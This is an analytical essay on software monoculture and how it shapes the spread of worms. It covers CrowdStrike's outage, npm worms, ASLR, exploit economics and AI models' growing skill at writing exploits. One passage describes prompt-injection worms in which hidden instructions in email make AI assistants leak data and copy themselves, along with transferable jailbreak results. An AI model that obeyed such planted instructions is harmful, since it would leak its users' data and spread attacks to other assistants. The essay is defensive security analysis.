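On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a product that watches computers for signs of attack. Windows machines that received it crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks had days of disruption.

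Like a very fast worm, the update reached millions of hosts before anyone could respond and affected only those with a particular weakness. It crashed more machines than most of the worms in the earlier table infected, although no attacker was involved and nothing copied itself.

The result largely fits the diversity argument. Falcon also runs on Macs and Linux, but those machines kept working because the faulty file was for Windows only. Organisations that used a mixture of systems, or Windows with a different security product, still had working computers. As with Code Red, the dominance of Windows was a poor guide to the damage. Only machines running both Windows and Falcon were affected, and they made up less than 1% of Windows machines.

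A deliberate attack could have spread further than the outage did. The outage stopped at the boundary between operating systems because CrowdStrike's engineers had made a mistake in one file. The update service already knows which operating system each customer runs, so an attacker who controlled it could have sent each kind of machine a file that worked on it. A company that runs both Windows and Linux as a precaution, but installs the same security product on both, has given one supplier a way into all of its machines.

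### Worms that travel with developers' passwords

In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread through a common tool, the public npm registry, from which programmers download packages of ready-made JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for login credentials. If it found any that allowed publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's own packages and published new versions, which infected the machines of other developers who installed them.

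The worm infected more than 500 packages, one of which had over two million downloads a week. GitHub, the company that runs npm, stopped the outbreak by removing the infected packages and blocking uploads that resembled them. A second version followed in November and infected almost 800 packages. Stolen credentials appeared in more than 25,000 public code repositories. GitHub and the packages' owners again removed the infected versions, and in December GitHub abolished an older type of publishing credential that did not expire.

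Host diversity offered little protection here. JavaScript runs on Windows, Macs and Linux, and the worm spread by using credentials as their owners would, without needing a programming error in any operating system. The victims all used npm and kept credentials where a program could read them. These shared traits are a monoculture by Geer's definition, and so were Mirai's factory passwords.

A few hundred packages are a tiny part of a registry of millions, but some packages are much more important than others. A popular package is a hub in the sense of the earlier network models. It reaches thousands of developers who have never had contact with one another, so an infection there can spread much further than one in a package that nobody uses.

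The way npm handles updates also helped the worm. Google's engineers noted in 2021 that npm developers commonly request the newest version of a package within a range, so they receive fixes the next time they build their software. Java developers usually name one exact version, which is partly why Log4j took so long to fix. The engineers added that automatic updates can bring in new problems along with the fixes. A system that distributes patches quickly can also quickly distribute a worm that has obtained a publisher's credentials, so premise 4 partly conflicts with itself.

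On the other hand, npm had one operator that could delete every infected package from the registry before new victims downloaded it. Nobody could remove Code Red centrally in this way. Central control over distribution lets one attack reach many hosts, but it also lets defenders stop the attack at a single point, unless the attacker also controls that point.

More package worms followed in 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists them among attacks and failures that have occurred outside laboratories, along with cases of AI agents publishing packages they had created themselves.

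### AI assistants as a common layer

Many people now let an AI assistant read their email, search their files and send messages for them. These assistants follow instructions written in text, and they cannot always tell their owner's instructions from those a stranger has put in an email. Two assistants can share this weakness even if one runs on a Mac and the other on Windows.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed that a piece of text could exploit the language model inside an email assistant to copy itself. They built email assistants in a laboratory and sent them a message with a hidden instruction. The assistants carried out the instruction, which could include leaking personal data, and repeated it in the emails they sent, so it reached the next assistant without anyone clicking on anything. The researchers named their worm Morris II and tested it with Google's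 Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the open model LLaVA.

ClawWorm, which researchers described in March 2026, was closer to real conditions because it attacked OpenClaw, an existing program for running personal AI agents, instead of assistants built for the experiment. Starting from a single message, it infected an agent, survived a restart and spread to other agents. The researchers tried it with several language models, some of which resisted it much better than others. Both of these worms attack AI models, whereas the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built uses an AI model to attack ordinary software.

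How far such a worm could spread depends on whether one text works on many models. The best-known evidence concerns texts that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed such texts on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones. At least one of their texts worked for 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% to GPT-4, but only 2% to Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, and getting a harmful answer is not the same as getting an assistant to pass on a message. Still, the results show that models from different companies can share a weakness that none of their makers intended, and that the amount of overlap varies widely.

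A language model also differs from an ordinary host because it may refuse an instruction once and follow it the next time. If a model follows a malicious instruction in 2% of cases, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a filter that blocks a message once will probably block it again. Still, because a model's response can vary, the vulnerable share of a population of assistants is not fixed, as it would be for hosts that either have a flaw or don't.

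Partial overlap between models may be enough for an outbreak. A worm might pass from each infected assistant to an average of 0.6 others of its own kind and 0.5 of a second kind. If only one kind is present, the reproduction number is 0.6 and the worm dies out. If both are present, each infected assistant infects an average of 1.1 others, and the worm can spread. Matsuoka gives a similar example with invented numbers, in which two groups that could not sustain an outbreak separately have a combined reproduction number of 1.092. Isolating the agents from one another and making it harder for an infection to persist lowers that number to 0.381.

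Matsuoka stresses that the harm depends on what an assistant has permission to do. An assistant without permission to delete files, for example, will not delete them, whatever it reads. Matsuoka's main concern is a hidden instruction that lies dormant in many agents until a later message activates it. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found that every part of such an attack had been demonstrated separately, but found no public case of a complete attack.

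A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the model or its filters for all customers at once, while operating system makers have to wait for users to install a patch. An outbreak among assistants that use that model might therefore end within hours of its discovery. People who run open models on their own machines would still each have to update their own copies.

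## Diversity added on purpose to identical software

Windows and Linux differ because different people wrote them, and an office has both only if someone chose to buy and maintain both. A software maker can also create differences deliberately, by varying details that users never notice in each copy of the same program. This engineered diversity is meant to make an exploit for one copy fail on another, while everyone still learns, buys and supports a single product.

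### Leaving details to chance

In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, Cohen (1993) blamed the success of attacks partly on defences that stay the same while attacks change. He proposed tools that automatically rewrite a program into different versions that give the same outputs for the same inputs. An attacker who defeats one version may then fail against another.

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley wanted to keep the benefits of uniformity, such as cheap mass production and easier debugging, but thought computers were more alike than those benefits required. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as how far apart two items are in memory. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, usually settled these details the same way every time, but Forrest and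 colleagues wanted compilers to settle them at random.

They tried this against a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more input than it has room for and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who knows exactly what is stored there can use the excess to take control. They changed a compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of eight, to all but the smallest blocks of temporary storage. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed, and two test programs ran about as fast as before. But because there were only eight possible amounts of padding, an exploit that depended on a single padded block would still work on about one copy in eight.

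### Why a fixed exploit crashes its target

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is the form of engineered diversity that most people now use. When a program starts, the operating system loads its code, libraries and data into memory, where every item has a numbered address. Without ASLR, many of these addresses are the same on every host that runs the same version. ASLR moves each large block by a random amount when the program starts, and the operating system adjusts the program's own references to match. It doesn't adjust a fixed address in an exploit, so on most hosts that address now contains the wrong thing or nothing, and the program crashes instead of giving the attacker control.

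A worm does not spread from a host where its exploit fails, as with the Windows NT hosts that Code Red II crashed. Suppose half of all hosts have a flaw, and each infected host contacts 1,000 others before its owner cleans it. The reproduction number is then 500. If the exploit works on only one of 65,536 equally likely memory layouts, and the worm tries each host once, the number falls to about 0.008 and the worm dies out.

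Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would include ASLR. eWeek reported that this would block most of the overflow tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks, and would create diversity within a single operating system. Geer called it "total vindication", though it was only partial, because the 2003 report had recommended competing operating systems and Windows still dominated the desktop. Windows worms also continued after ASLR was introduced. Most of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, which included ASLR.

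### Guessing the layout

The calculation above gives the worm one try per host. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested what happens when the attacker can keep trying. They added a flaw modelled on a real one to the Apache web server and attacked it on a Linux machine with ASLR. The machine used 32-bit addresses, as most did then, which left only 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible positions, for the block of memory the attacker had to locate. Whenever a wrong guess crashed part of the server, Apache started a replacement with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out each failed guess. In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

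The conditions favoured the attacker, because the two machines shared a fast local network and the server handled up to 150 connections at once. Still, if a worm needed 216 seconds per victim and already knew where its targets were, the number of infected hosts could double every 3.6 minutes and pass 75,000, roughly Slammer's total, in about an hour. Shacham and colleagues concluded that this kind of randomisation slowed worms only a little on 32-bit machines.

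Choosing a new layout after every crash only doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, the same gain as adding one random bit. With *n* random bits there are 2ⁿ possible layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try each one in turn and needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ guesses on average. If it changes after every crash, a failed guess rules nothing out, and the average rises to 2ⁿ.

Adding more bits helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation. An attacker making about 150 guesses a second, as in their experiment, would then need more than a century on average to find the right layout. Most laptops and servers are now 64-bit, but their operating systems do not always randomise that many bits, and many cheap connected devices still have 32-bit processors.

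A long series of crashes should also alert the owner, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help much, because few administrators could diagnose an attack in under four minutes. A program that shut the server down after a crash would let anyone take it offline.

### A different copy for every customer

In *E unibus pluram* (2010), Franz proposed an app store with a "multicompiler" that would produce a unique but functionally identical version of a program for each download. Such a compiler can vary much more about a program than ASLR does. It can reorder functions, replace instructions with equivalent ones, or add instructions that do nothing.

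In *SoK* (2014), Larsen, Homescu and colleagues surveyed more than two dozen methods of diversifying software. Those that varied programs before distribution generally slowed them by 1% to 11%. The survey cites an estimate that a defence must slow programs by less than 5–10% to be widely adopted, and some of these methods were fast enough by that measure. But ASLR was the only defence based on random variation in general use at the time.

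Maintenance is one obstacle. Software makers rely on automatic crash reports to find faults, but if every copy has a different layout, the same fault produces a different report from each user. If the copies also differ on disk, each needs its own patch, which could slow the patching that premise 4 of the diversity argument depends on. ASLR avoids the patching problem because everyone installs the same file, and the layout varies only when the file is loaded into memory.

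However, varying a program from one release to the next could help premise 4 hold. Attackers compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack users who haven't installed the update. Larsen and colleagues describe methods that rearrange the whole program with each release, so the real change is hard to find among thousands of artificial ones.

To measure how different such copies are, Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, compiled 100 variants of a set of over 100 small programs. They counted the code fragments useful to an attacker that did the same thing at the same address in every variant of a group. When the compiler only shuffled functions, 26% of the fragments survived across two variants and 8% across larger groups. For the other methods, the share eventually fell below 5%. Many attacks need 10 to 20 different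 fragments, so they judged that these methods came close to preventing such attacks outright.

### Attackers who look first

ASLR and varied compilation both depend on the attacker not knowing the layout. ASLR moves a whole library by the same amount, so a single leaked address can reveal where everything else in it is. Finer variation forces the attacker to learn more addresses, but Larsen and colleagues describe two demonstrations that defeated it. In one, an attack read a running program's code from memory and built an exploit to fit. In the other, researchers learned what they needed about a web server just by watching which of their attempts crashed it.

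Neither demonstration required a person or an AI model to study each target. The researchers automated the observation once, and could repeat it on other copies with the same flaw. Different products usually need different exploits, as Windows and Linux do, but randomised copies of one program all have the same flaw, and an exploit that first learns the layout can work on all of them. Engineered diversity makes that exploit harder to write, often because it requires a second flaw that leaks information. It therefore supports premise 3, the effort needed to produce exploits, more than premise 2, the rarity of flaws that nearly all hosts share.

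Coffman and Gearhart expect the cost of attacking each additional copy to stay level at first, then fall as the attacker finds what the variants have in common, until diversity brings no further benefit. An AI model that could find these common features quickly would shorten the period of protection. *ExploitBench* (2026) tested AI models on 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and Edge, which is protected by ASLR and several other defences. An unreleased model ran code of its choice in 18 cases, while the public models of the time stalled at earlier stages. The result does not isolate the effect of ASLR, but ASLR and the other defences together did not stop the strongest model. *ExploitGym* (2026) similarly tests whether AI agents can get past such layers of defence.

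Defenders who frequently change a program's layout gain little protection against guessing, but they limit how long a leaked layout is useful. Larsen and colleagues also describe "booby traps", pieces of code that a program never reaches in normal use. An attacker who guesses wrongly may run one and set off an alarm.

### Comparing copies as they run

*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, proposes running several variants of a program side by side on the same input while a monitor checks for differences in what they do. Suppose two copies of a web server have no memory addresses in common. An exploit that relies on an address in the first copy will crash the second, and the monitor can stop both. The layouts don't need to be secret, because even an attacker who knows both still needs a single input that takes over both copies at once.

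*Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, extended this approach to a class of attacks that corrupt a program's data. Against the kinds of attack its designers anticipated, the approach withstands an observant attacker better than other forms of engineered diversity, but running two copies takes roughly twice the computing power.

Combining more diversity methods does not always make a system that runs variants of a program side by side safer. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) describes combinations that an attacker could defeat in such a system, although each method was sound on its own.

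### Mistakes that every copy keeps

Automatic rewriting preserves a program's logic, including any errors in it. If a payroll program lets any employee open anyone's payslip, every randomised copy will do the same. Running two copies side by side doesn't help, because both will show the payslip.

ASLR also does not protect against stolen or factory-set passwords, which work whatever the memory layout. It would not have stopped Mirai or Shai-Hulud, and it did not matter once NotPetya had an administrator's login. Forrest and colleagues recognised in 1997 that changes to compilers would help mainly against buffer overflows. They thought such changes were unlikely to prevent errors where two programs interfere with each other through a shared file, and expected cryptography to be more useful for insecure connections. For mistakes in a computer's settings, they suggested giving system files different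 names on each machine, but warned that this would make administration unreasonably complicated without special tools.

In *Software diversity* (2012), Neti, Somayaji and Locasto reached a similar judgement 15 years after the 1997 paper, which Somayaji had also worked on. They wrote that randomisation can be very effective against memory errors, but that nobody had shown it to make software more secure in general. They thought that reducing the flaws hosts share would require software that behaves differently on each computer, which ASLR does not provide.

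### Programs that AI writes many times over

Developers can write the same program several times, independently, so that the versions behave differently when something goes wrong. Engineers have long done this for aircraft. Larsen and colleagues considered it far too expensive for most software, but AI models now make the extra versions cheap to write.

For *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues had 14 AI models write thousands of programs for three exercises in four programming languages. They compared these with about 19,000 programs that people had written before such models were common. They paired programs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input. If failures were independent, pairing programs that each fail once in 10,000 inputs would make failures 10,000 times less frequent.

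On one exercise, at that failure rate, pairs of human-written programs achieved a 168-fold improvement, pairs of AI-written programs about 3,300-fold, and mixed pairs about 6,300-fold. On another exercise, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, the improvements were 212-fold, 119-fold and 407-fold, whereas independent failures would have given 100,000-fold. AI models can also have a lot in common. On the third exercise, the commercial models' programs failed often on 98 of the 99 test cases, many of which human-written programs handled much better. Almeida and colleagues suspected that details such as the exact output format caused these failures.

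Using models from several companies may not add much variety. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, compared the solutions that 24 models wrote for 1,000 programming problems with human solutions. Without special instructions, the most varied model reached about 31% of human diversity, and the best prompting method raised this to about 70%. Pooling the ordinary solutions of all 24 models gave less variety than prompting one model well, because the models tended towards the approach most popular among people. As AI writes more software, rival products could become more alike without sharing any library. But programs that use the same approach can still have different flaws, which Jangra and Muresan did not measure.

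Almeida and colleagues measured accidental failures, but an attacker can search for the rare input that makes two versions fail together. Giving the versions to different hosts may be more useful against a worm. If ten versions were in equal use and shared no flaw, one exploit could enter at most 10% of the hosts. But someone would have to test and patch all ten, and each might have new flaws. The benefit would also depend on how often AI-written versions of real network software share an exploitable flaw, which neither study measured.

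## What it costs to attack many kinds of system

If ten versions of a program have no flaw in common and each runs on a tenth of the hosts, a worm with one exploit can infect at most a tenth of them. A second exploit raises that to a fifth. The damage ceiling therefore depends heavily on premise 3, that each further exploit takes scarce skill and time. Critics disputed that premise long before AI models could write exploits.

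### Two attacks at once

*USENIX '04*, a blogger's notes from the audience (cdevers, 2004), describes Charney's objection in the 2004 debate with Geer. Charney said that an even split between Windows and Linux would not necessarily help, because one attack could hit both platforms, or an attacker could launch two in parallel. eWeek reported his remark that the world would need millions of operating systems. He based that remark on the traffic Slammer caused. Parallel attacks are a more direct objection to the diversity argument, because they would raise the share of hosts that are vulnerable.

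Worms that spread by several routes already existed. Staniford and colleagues counted at least five for Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, including email, shared folders and the back doors that Code Red II had left behind. Geer agreed in the debate that viruses had used multiple routes ever since. But all of Nimda's routes led into Windows machines. They helped it get past firewalls and infect machines that lacked one of the flaws but had another. The Morris worm, which carried code for two types of machine, is closer to what Charney had in mind.

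Geer answered that attackers in a monoculture need to know only one target well, while in a much more diverse environment they would need far more skill to keep the access they had. This doesn't contradict Charney, because diversity makes a double attack more expensive but does not prevent it. How much that helps depends on the price of an exploit.

### Adding up the shares

Suppose there are *k* kinds of host, equally common and with no flaw in common, and a worm has *m* exploits, each for a different kind. Its reach is then at most

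*m*/*k*.

Suppose hosts are split evenly among *k* kinds and each exploit works on only one kind. An attacker with a budget *B* who pays *c* per exploit can afford *B*/*c* of them, so the worm can reach at most *B*/(*ck*) of the hosts, capped at 100%. The actual reach can be lower, because an exploit may not work on every host of its kind.

If hosts are split evenly among ten kinds of system and each exploit costs $1 million (an invented price), a budget of $2 million buys two exploits and reaches 20% of hosts. If the price falls to $20,000, all ten exploits cost $200,000, a tenth of that budget. Limiting the same attacker to 20% of hosts would then require 500 kinds of system, or a million kinds if exploits cost $10 each. Charney's "millions" would therefore be about right if exploits were nearly free, but far too high at 2004 prices.

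Some platforms are more common than others. The table compares ten equally common kinds of system with ten whose shares are 50%, 20%, 10%, 6%, 4%, 3%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 1%. These unequal shares are invented, but roughly similar to those on the San Diego campus that Junqueira and colleagues studied.

| Exploits | Reach, equal kinds | Reach, unequal kinds | Cost at $1 million each | Cost at $20,000 each |
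|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | $2 million | $40,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 80% | $3 million | $60,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | $5 million | $100,000 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | $10 million | $200,000 |

An attacker starts with the most common platform, so $2 million now reaches 70% of hosts instead of 20%. The cost of attacking the rare platforms still gives them some protection, because the last five exploits cost as much as the first five but add only 10% of hosts.

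Several measures express such a mixture as a single number. *Network Diversity*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses one from ecology, the number of equally common kinds that would be just as diverse. For the unequal shares in the table, it is 4.8. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, by Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), uses an index from economics that adds up the squares of the percentage shares. Here it is 3,076, and economists consider a market above 2,500 very concentrated. Neither number replaces the table. For example, two exploits would reach about 41% of hosts if there were 4.8 equal kinds, but they reach 70% of this population.

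Time, as well as money, limits how many useful exploits a team can have at once, because an exploit loses most of its value once owners install a patch. If each exploit takes a year to build and stays useful for two years, the team never has more than about two. A team that builds one a week would have about a hundred. If defenders then cut an exploit's useful life to a month, the faster team would have about four. Premises 3 and 4 therefore depend on each other.

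An attacker may also get exploits without building them. The makers of WannaCry and EternalRocks took theirs from leaked National Security Agency tools. Such leaks weaken premise 3 for everyone at once.

### When a minority platform is worth attacking

Attackers who want money may ignore a rare platform even if they could break into it. According to MIT Technology Review (2004), there is little reason to write a program that affects 4% of computer users when the same time could produce one that affects 96%.

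O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, turned this into a small game-theory model. A criminal chooses between Windows PCs, whose antivirus software catches 80% of new malware, and Macs, which have no antivirus software. If *s* is the share of machines that run Windows and *v* is the value of an infected machine, attacking Windows is worth (1 − 0.8)*sv* and attacking Macs is worth (1 − *s*)*v*. The two are equal when *s* is 5/6, so criminals should turn to Macs once Macs have a sixth of the market.

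Attackers turned to Macs sooner than the model predicted. In April 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 700,000 Macs, when Apple's market share was about 11%. An article on MacSurfer suggests that better antivirus software was the reason. If antivirus software on PCs catches a share *d* of new malware, the threshold for Macs is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). The weakest product in a March 2012 test caught 93%, which lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 6.5%. The threshold is so sensitive to *d* that the model is not much use for predicting when attacks will happen, but it does show that better protection for the majority can push attackers towards the minority.

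O'Donnell acknowledged that the model leaves out the cost of switching to a new platform, the subject of premise 3. Attackers did face this cost at the time. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware but had to build their own tools to attack Macs.

Suppose there are a million hosts, each worth $5 to a criminal. If an exploit costs $1 million, a platform is worth attacking only if it has more than 20% of the hosts. Only the largest platform in the table does. If an exploit costs $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.4% and all ten platforms are worth attacking, so the smaller ones are no longer protected by their size.

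Users and software makers also respond to attacks, and *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models them along with the attackers. In this model, attacks on a platform increase with its market share whatever its defences, and better security can attract so many users that the platform becomes a more tempting target. All of this applies to attackers who weigh costs against income. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible doesn't need each exploit to pay for itself, and Witty's author chose a product with few users.

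### Several zero-days on the way to one target

Variety can also protect a single valuable machine, such as the server with the accountancy office's tax records. An attacker on the internet may have to break into one machine, use it to reach another, and so on. *k-Zero Day Safety* proposes counting how many different zero-days the attacker would need to reach the target, with a higher count meaning a safer target.

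Zhang and colleagues build on this count by dividing the smallest number of different products on any route by the smallest number of steps on any route. In their example, the shortest route to the target takes three break-ins, through a web server, a remote login service and then another web server. If both web servers run the same software, an attacker needs only two zero-days for the three steps, and the ratio is 2/3. The owner could raise it to 1 by running a different product at each step.

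How much variety helps also depends on which parts of the systems differ. If three web servers run different software but use files on the same storage server, a worm that can break into only one of them may still spread to the others through those files.

A chain of zero-days is more sensitive to the attacker's skill than a broad repertoire is. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of producing any particular exploit, and a target requires three. The chance of producing all three is 0.1%. If a new tool raises the chance for each exploit to 50%, the chance of producing all three rises 125-fold, to 12.5%. The number of platforms the attacker can expect to enter, out of ten, rises only fivefold, from one to five.

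### Sparse or dense

The arithmetic so far assumes that an attacker who pays for another exploit can get one, which depends on how many flaws there are. In 2014 Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, and Geer took up the question in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014). In the text of the speech on the security company Immunity's mailing list, Geer explains that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while fixing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference.

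Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the many easy ones would still help a lot. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes both and argues that modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. This claim could be true even if the remaining flaws were very hard to find, so it doesn't establish how much the next one would cost.

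Suppose each of ten platforms starts with *N* flaws that a worm could use, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw. The chance that a given platform has at least one flaw left is 1 − 0.9ᴺ.

| Usable flaws per platform, *N* | Chance that a given platform has one left | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 0.05% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 98% |

With six flaws per platform, even an attacker who finds everything the defenders missed can enter fewer than five of the ten platforms on average. With 60 flaws per platform and equally good defenders, the same attacker can almost certainly enter all ten. Diversity therefore puts a firm cap on a worm's reach only if usable flaws are sparse; otherwise, the cap depends on the attacker having a small budget.

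Exploit prices don't show which case is real. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. RAND also found that most of the price reflects short supply and the value of the exploit, not the labour of making it. If so, a price of $1 million overstates the cost of building an exploit, and a new source of supply could lower the price quickly.

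### What Mythos Preview could exploit

AI models have become such a source. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally. When asked to, as of April 2026, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Engineers with no security training asked it for a remote exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This bears directly on Geer's argument that diversity raises the skill attackers need, because the model supplied the skill these engineers lacked.

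The improvement over earlier models was sudden. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, not different flaws, and the test left out the sandbox that normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer.

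A worm that spreads without a user's click has to take control of each host over the network, and many of the model's exploits don't do that. The phrase "every major operating system" therefore does not imply that the model could have supplied a worm with a way into every machine.

| Target | Result | A way in for a worm? | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Crashes any machine that answers over TCP | No, it gives no control | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs |
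| FreeBSD | Full control of servers that offer a common file-sharing service | Yes | Several hours |
| Linux, over the network | Many flaws, but no working exploit | No | Several thousand runs |
| Linux, from an ordinary account | Full control | Only after another way in | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 for two known flaws |
| Web browsers | In one case, control of the operating system's core | Only if someone visits a web page | Not published |

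The most quoted price, $20,000, comes from the OpenBSD search, which turned up a 27-year-old flaw in a system known for its security, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so $20,000 is the price of searching one operating system thoroughly. The search did not produce an exploit that a worm could use to copy itself.

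Linux is the most important exception, because it runs so many of the world's servers. Mythos Preview found flaws in it that an outsider could trigger over the network, but Linux's layers of defence stopped the model from exploiting any of them. If each run cost about $20, as for OpenBSD, the several thousand runs cost perhaps $100,000 in total. This evidence suggests that flaws a worm can use are much rarer than flaws in general, which are common.

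Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that are hard barriers from those that mainly add friction by making an attack tedious. They expect friction to protect much less against models that can do tedious work at scale. Host diversity is mostly friction, because someone who has built an attack on Windows can still attack Linux but has to repeat the work.

### Prices in later tests

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separates finding flaws from building exploits, as Halstead and Righetti do. *ExploitGym* tests exploit building. It gives an AI agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it, which the agent must turn into an exploit that runs code of its choice. With standard defences switched off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each, or roughly $260 per success.

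The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with defences such as ASLR switched on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Dividing the cost of GPT-5.5's original attempts by 21 gives about $1,500 per exploit. That is several times the cost without the defences, but still a small fraction of the cost of a year of an expert's time. The tasks cover Linux, a browser engine and ordinary programs, but not Windows or phones.

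*ExploitGym* also provides some evidence on the density of usable flaws. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of the targets, but in 90 cases it did not use the assigned flaw. Usually it had noticed a more useful one nearby while studying the one it was assigned. Some of these may have been known flaws in old versions, and the defences were off. Still, usable flaws in that software are unlikely to be sparse if an agent finds another way in so often.

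Well-defended software was harder to exploit. *ExploitBench* tested models on browser flaws with every standard defence left on, and Google offers a $10,000 bounty for the first working exploit of each flaw. Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, did best. GPT-5.5 was the only public model that got its own code to run, and it did so on one flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within a month. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to catch up. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. On the institute's hardest separate tasks, which include building exploits, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5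 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and a previously unsolved attack in three of ten.

The institute measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend.

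A company that runs its own model can refuse to help attackers. OpenAI's usual filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts when the *ExploitGym* researchers switched them back on. Nobody can impose such filters on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved only four of the *ExploitGym* tasks. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November its successor, GLM-5.3, solved 130 with an ordinary coding tool. With a system that divides the work among several agents, GLM-5.3 solved 157 of the 485 tasks attempted, the same number that Mythos Preview had solved in the spring. GLM-5.3 had eight hours per task with this system, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Even so, an open-weight model reached roughly the same level of skill only about six months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld.

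The open models are also cheap. With the slightly older GLM-5.2, the same system produced about 19 working exploits per $1,000, or around $53 each. Ten exploits would cost $530 at that rate, which is unrealistically low for a worm's repertoire because someone had already found the flaws and supplied an input that triggered each one. The figure is closer to the cost of attacking hosts whose owners have not yet installed a patch, which is how most of the large worms of the past spread.

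The effort needed to write an exploit also differs between platforms. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested agents on known flaws in the core of Linux and Windows. The agents had to produce one building block of an exploit, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen piece of memory. Without an example that triggered the flaw, the best agent solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only one of 20 Windows tasks. With an example, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. Jang and colleagues caution that the Windows tasks also differed in their goals, their tools and the availability of source code, so the gap may not come from the operating system itself. The models were also older than those in Wang and colleagues' tests. But an attacker faces some of the same differences, so the assumption that every further exploit takes the same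 effort is probably wrong.

If exploits for most platforms become cheap but some platforms resist much longer, a worm's reach depends less on the number of platforms than on the share of hosts running the most resistant ones. Suppose exploits in the unequal example cost $20,000 each, but none is available at any price for the platform with 20% of hosts. A worm can then reach at most 80% of hosts, however large the attacker's budget. If the platform with 50% of hosts resists instead, the limit is 50%. A rare platform that resists protects its own users but hardly reduces the worm's total reach. None of these tests required a model to spread copies of itself, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first.

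## An AI worm tested on a mixed network

In those tests, a model attacked one target at a time and never had to spread. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues published a study in which a model had to do both, the most direct test so far of whether an adaptive worm can overcome host diversity. They released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 varied hosts in 15 week-long runs. On average, the worm got copies of itself running on 20.4 of the hosts.

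### Attacks worked out on the spot

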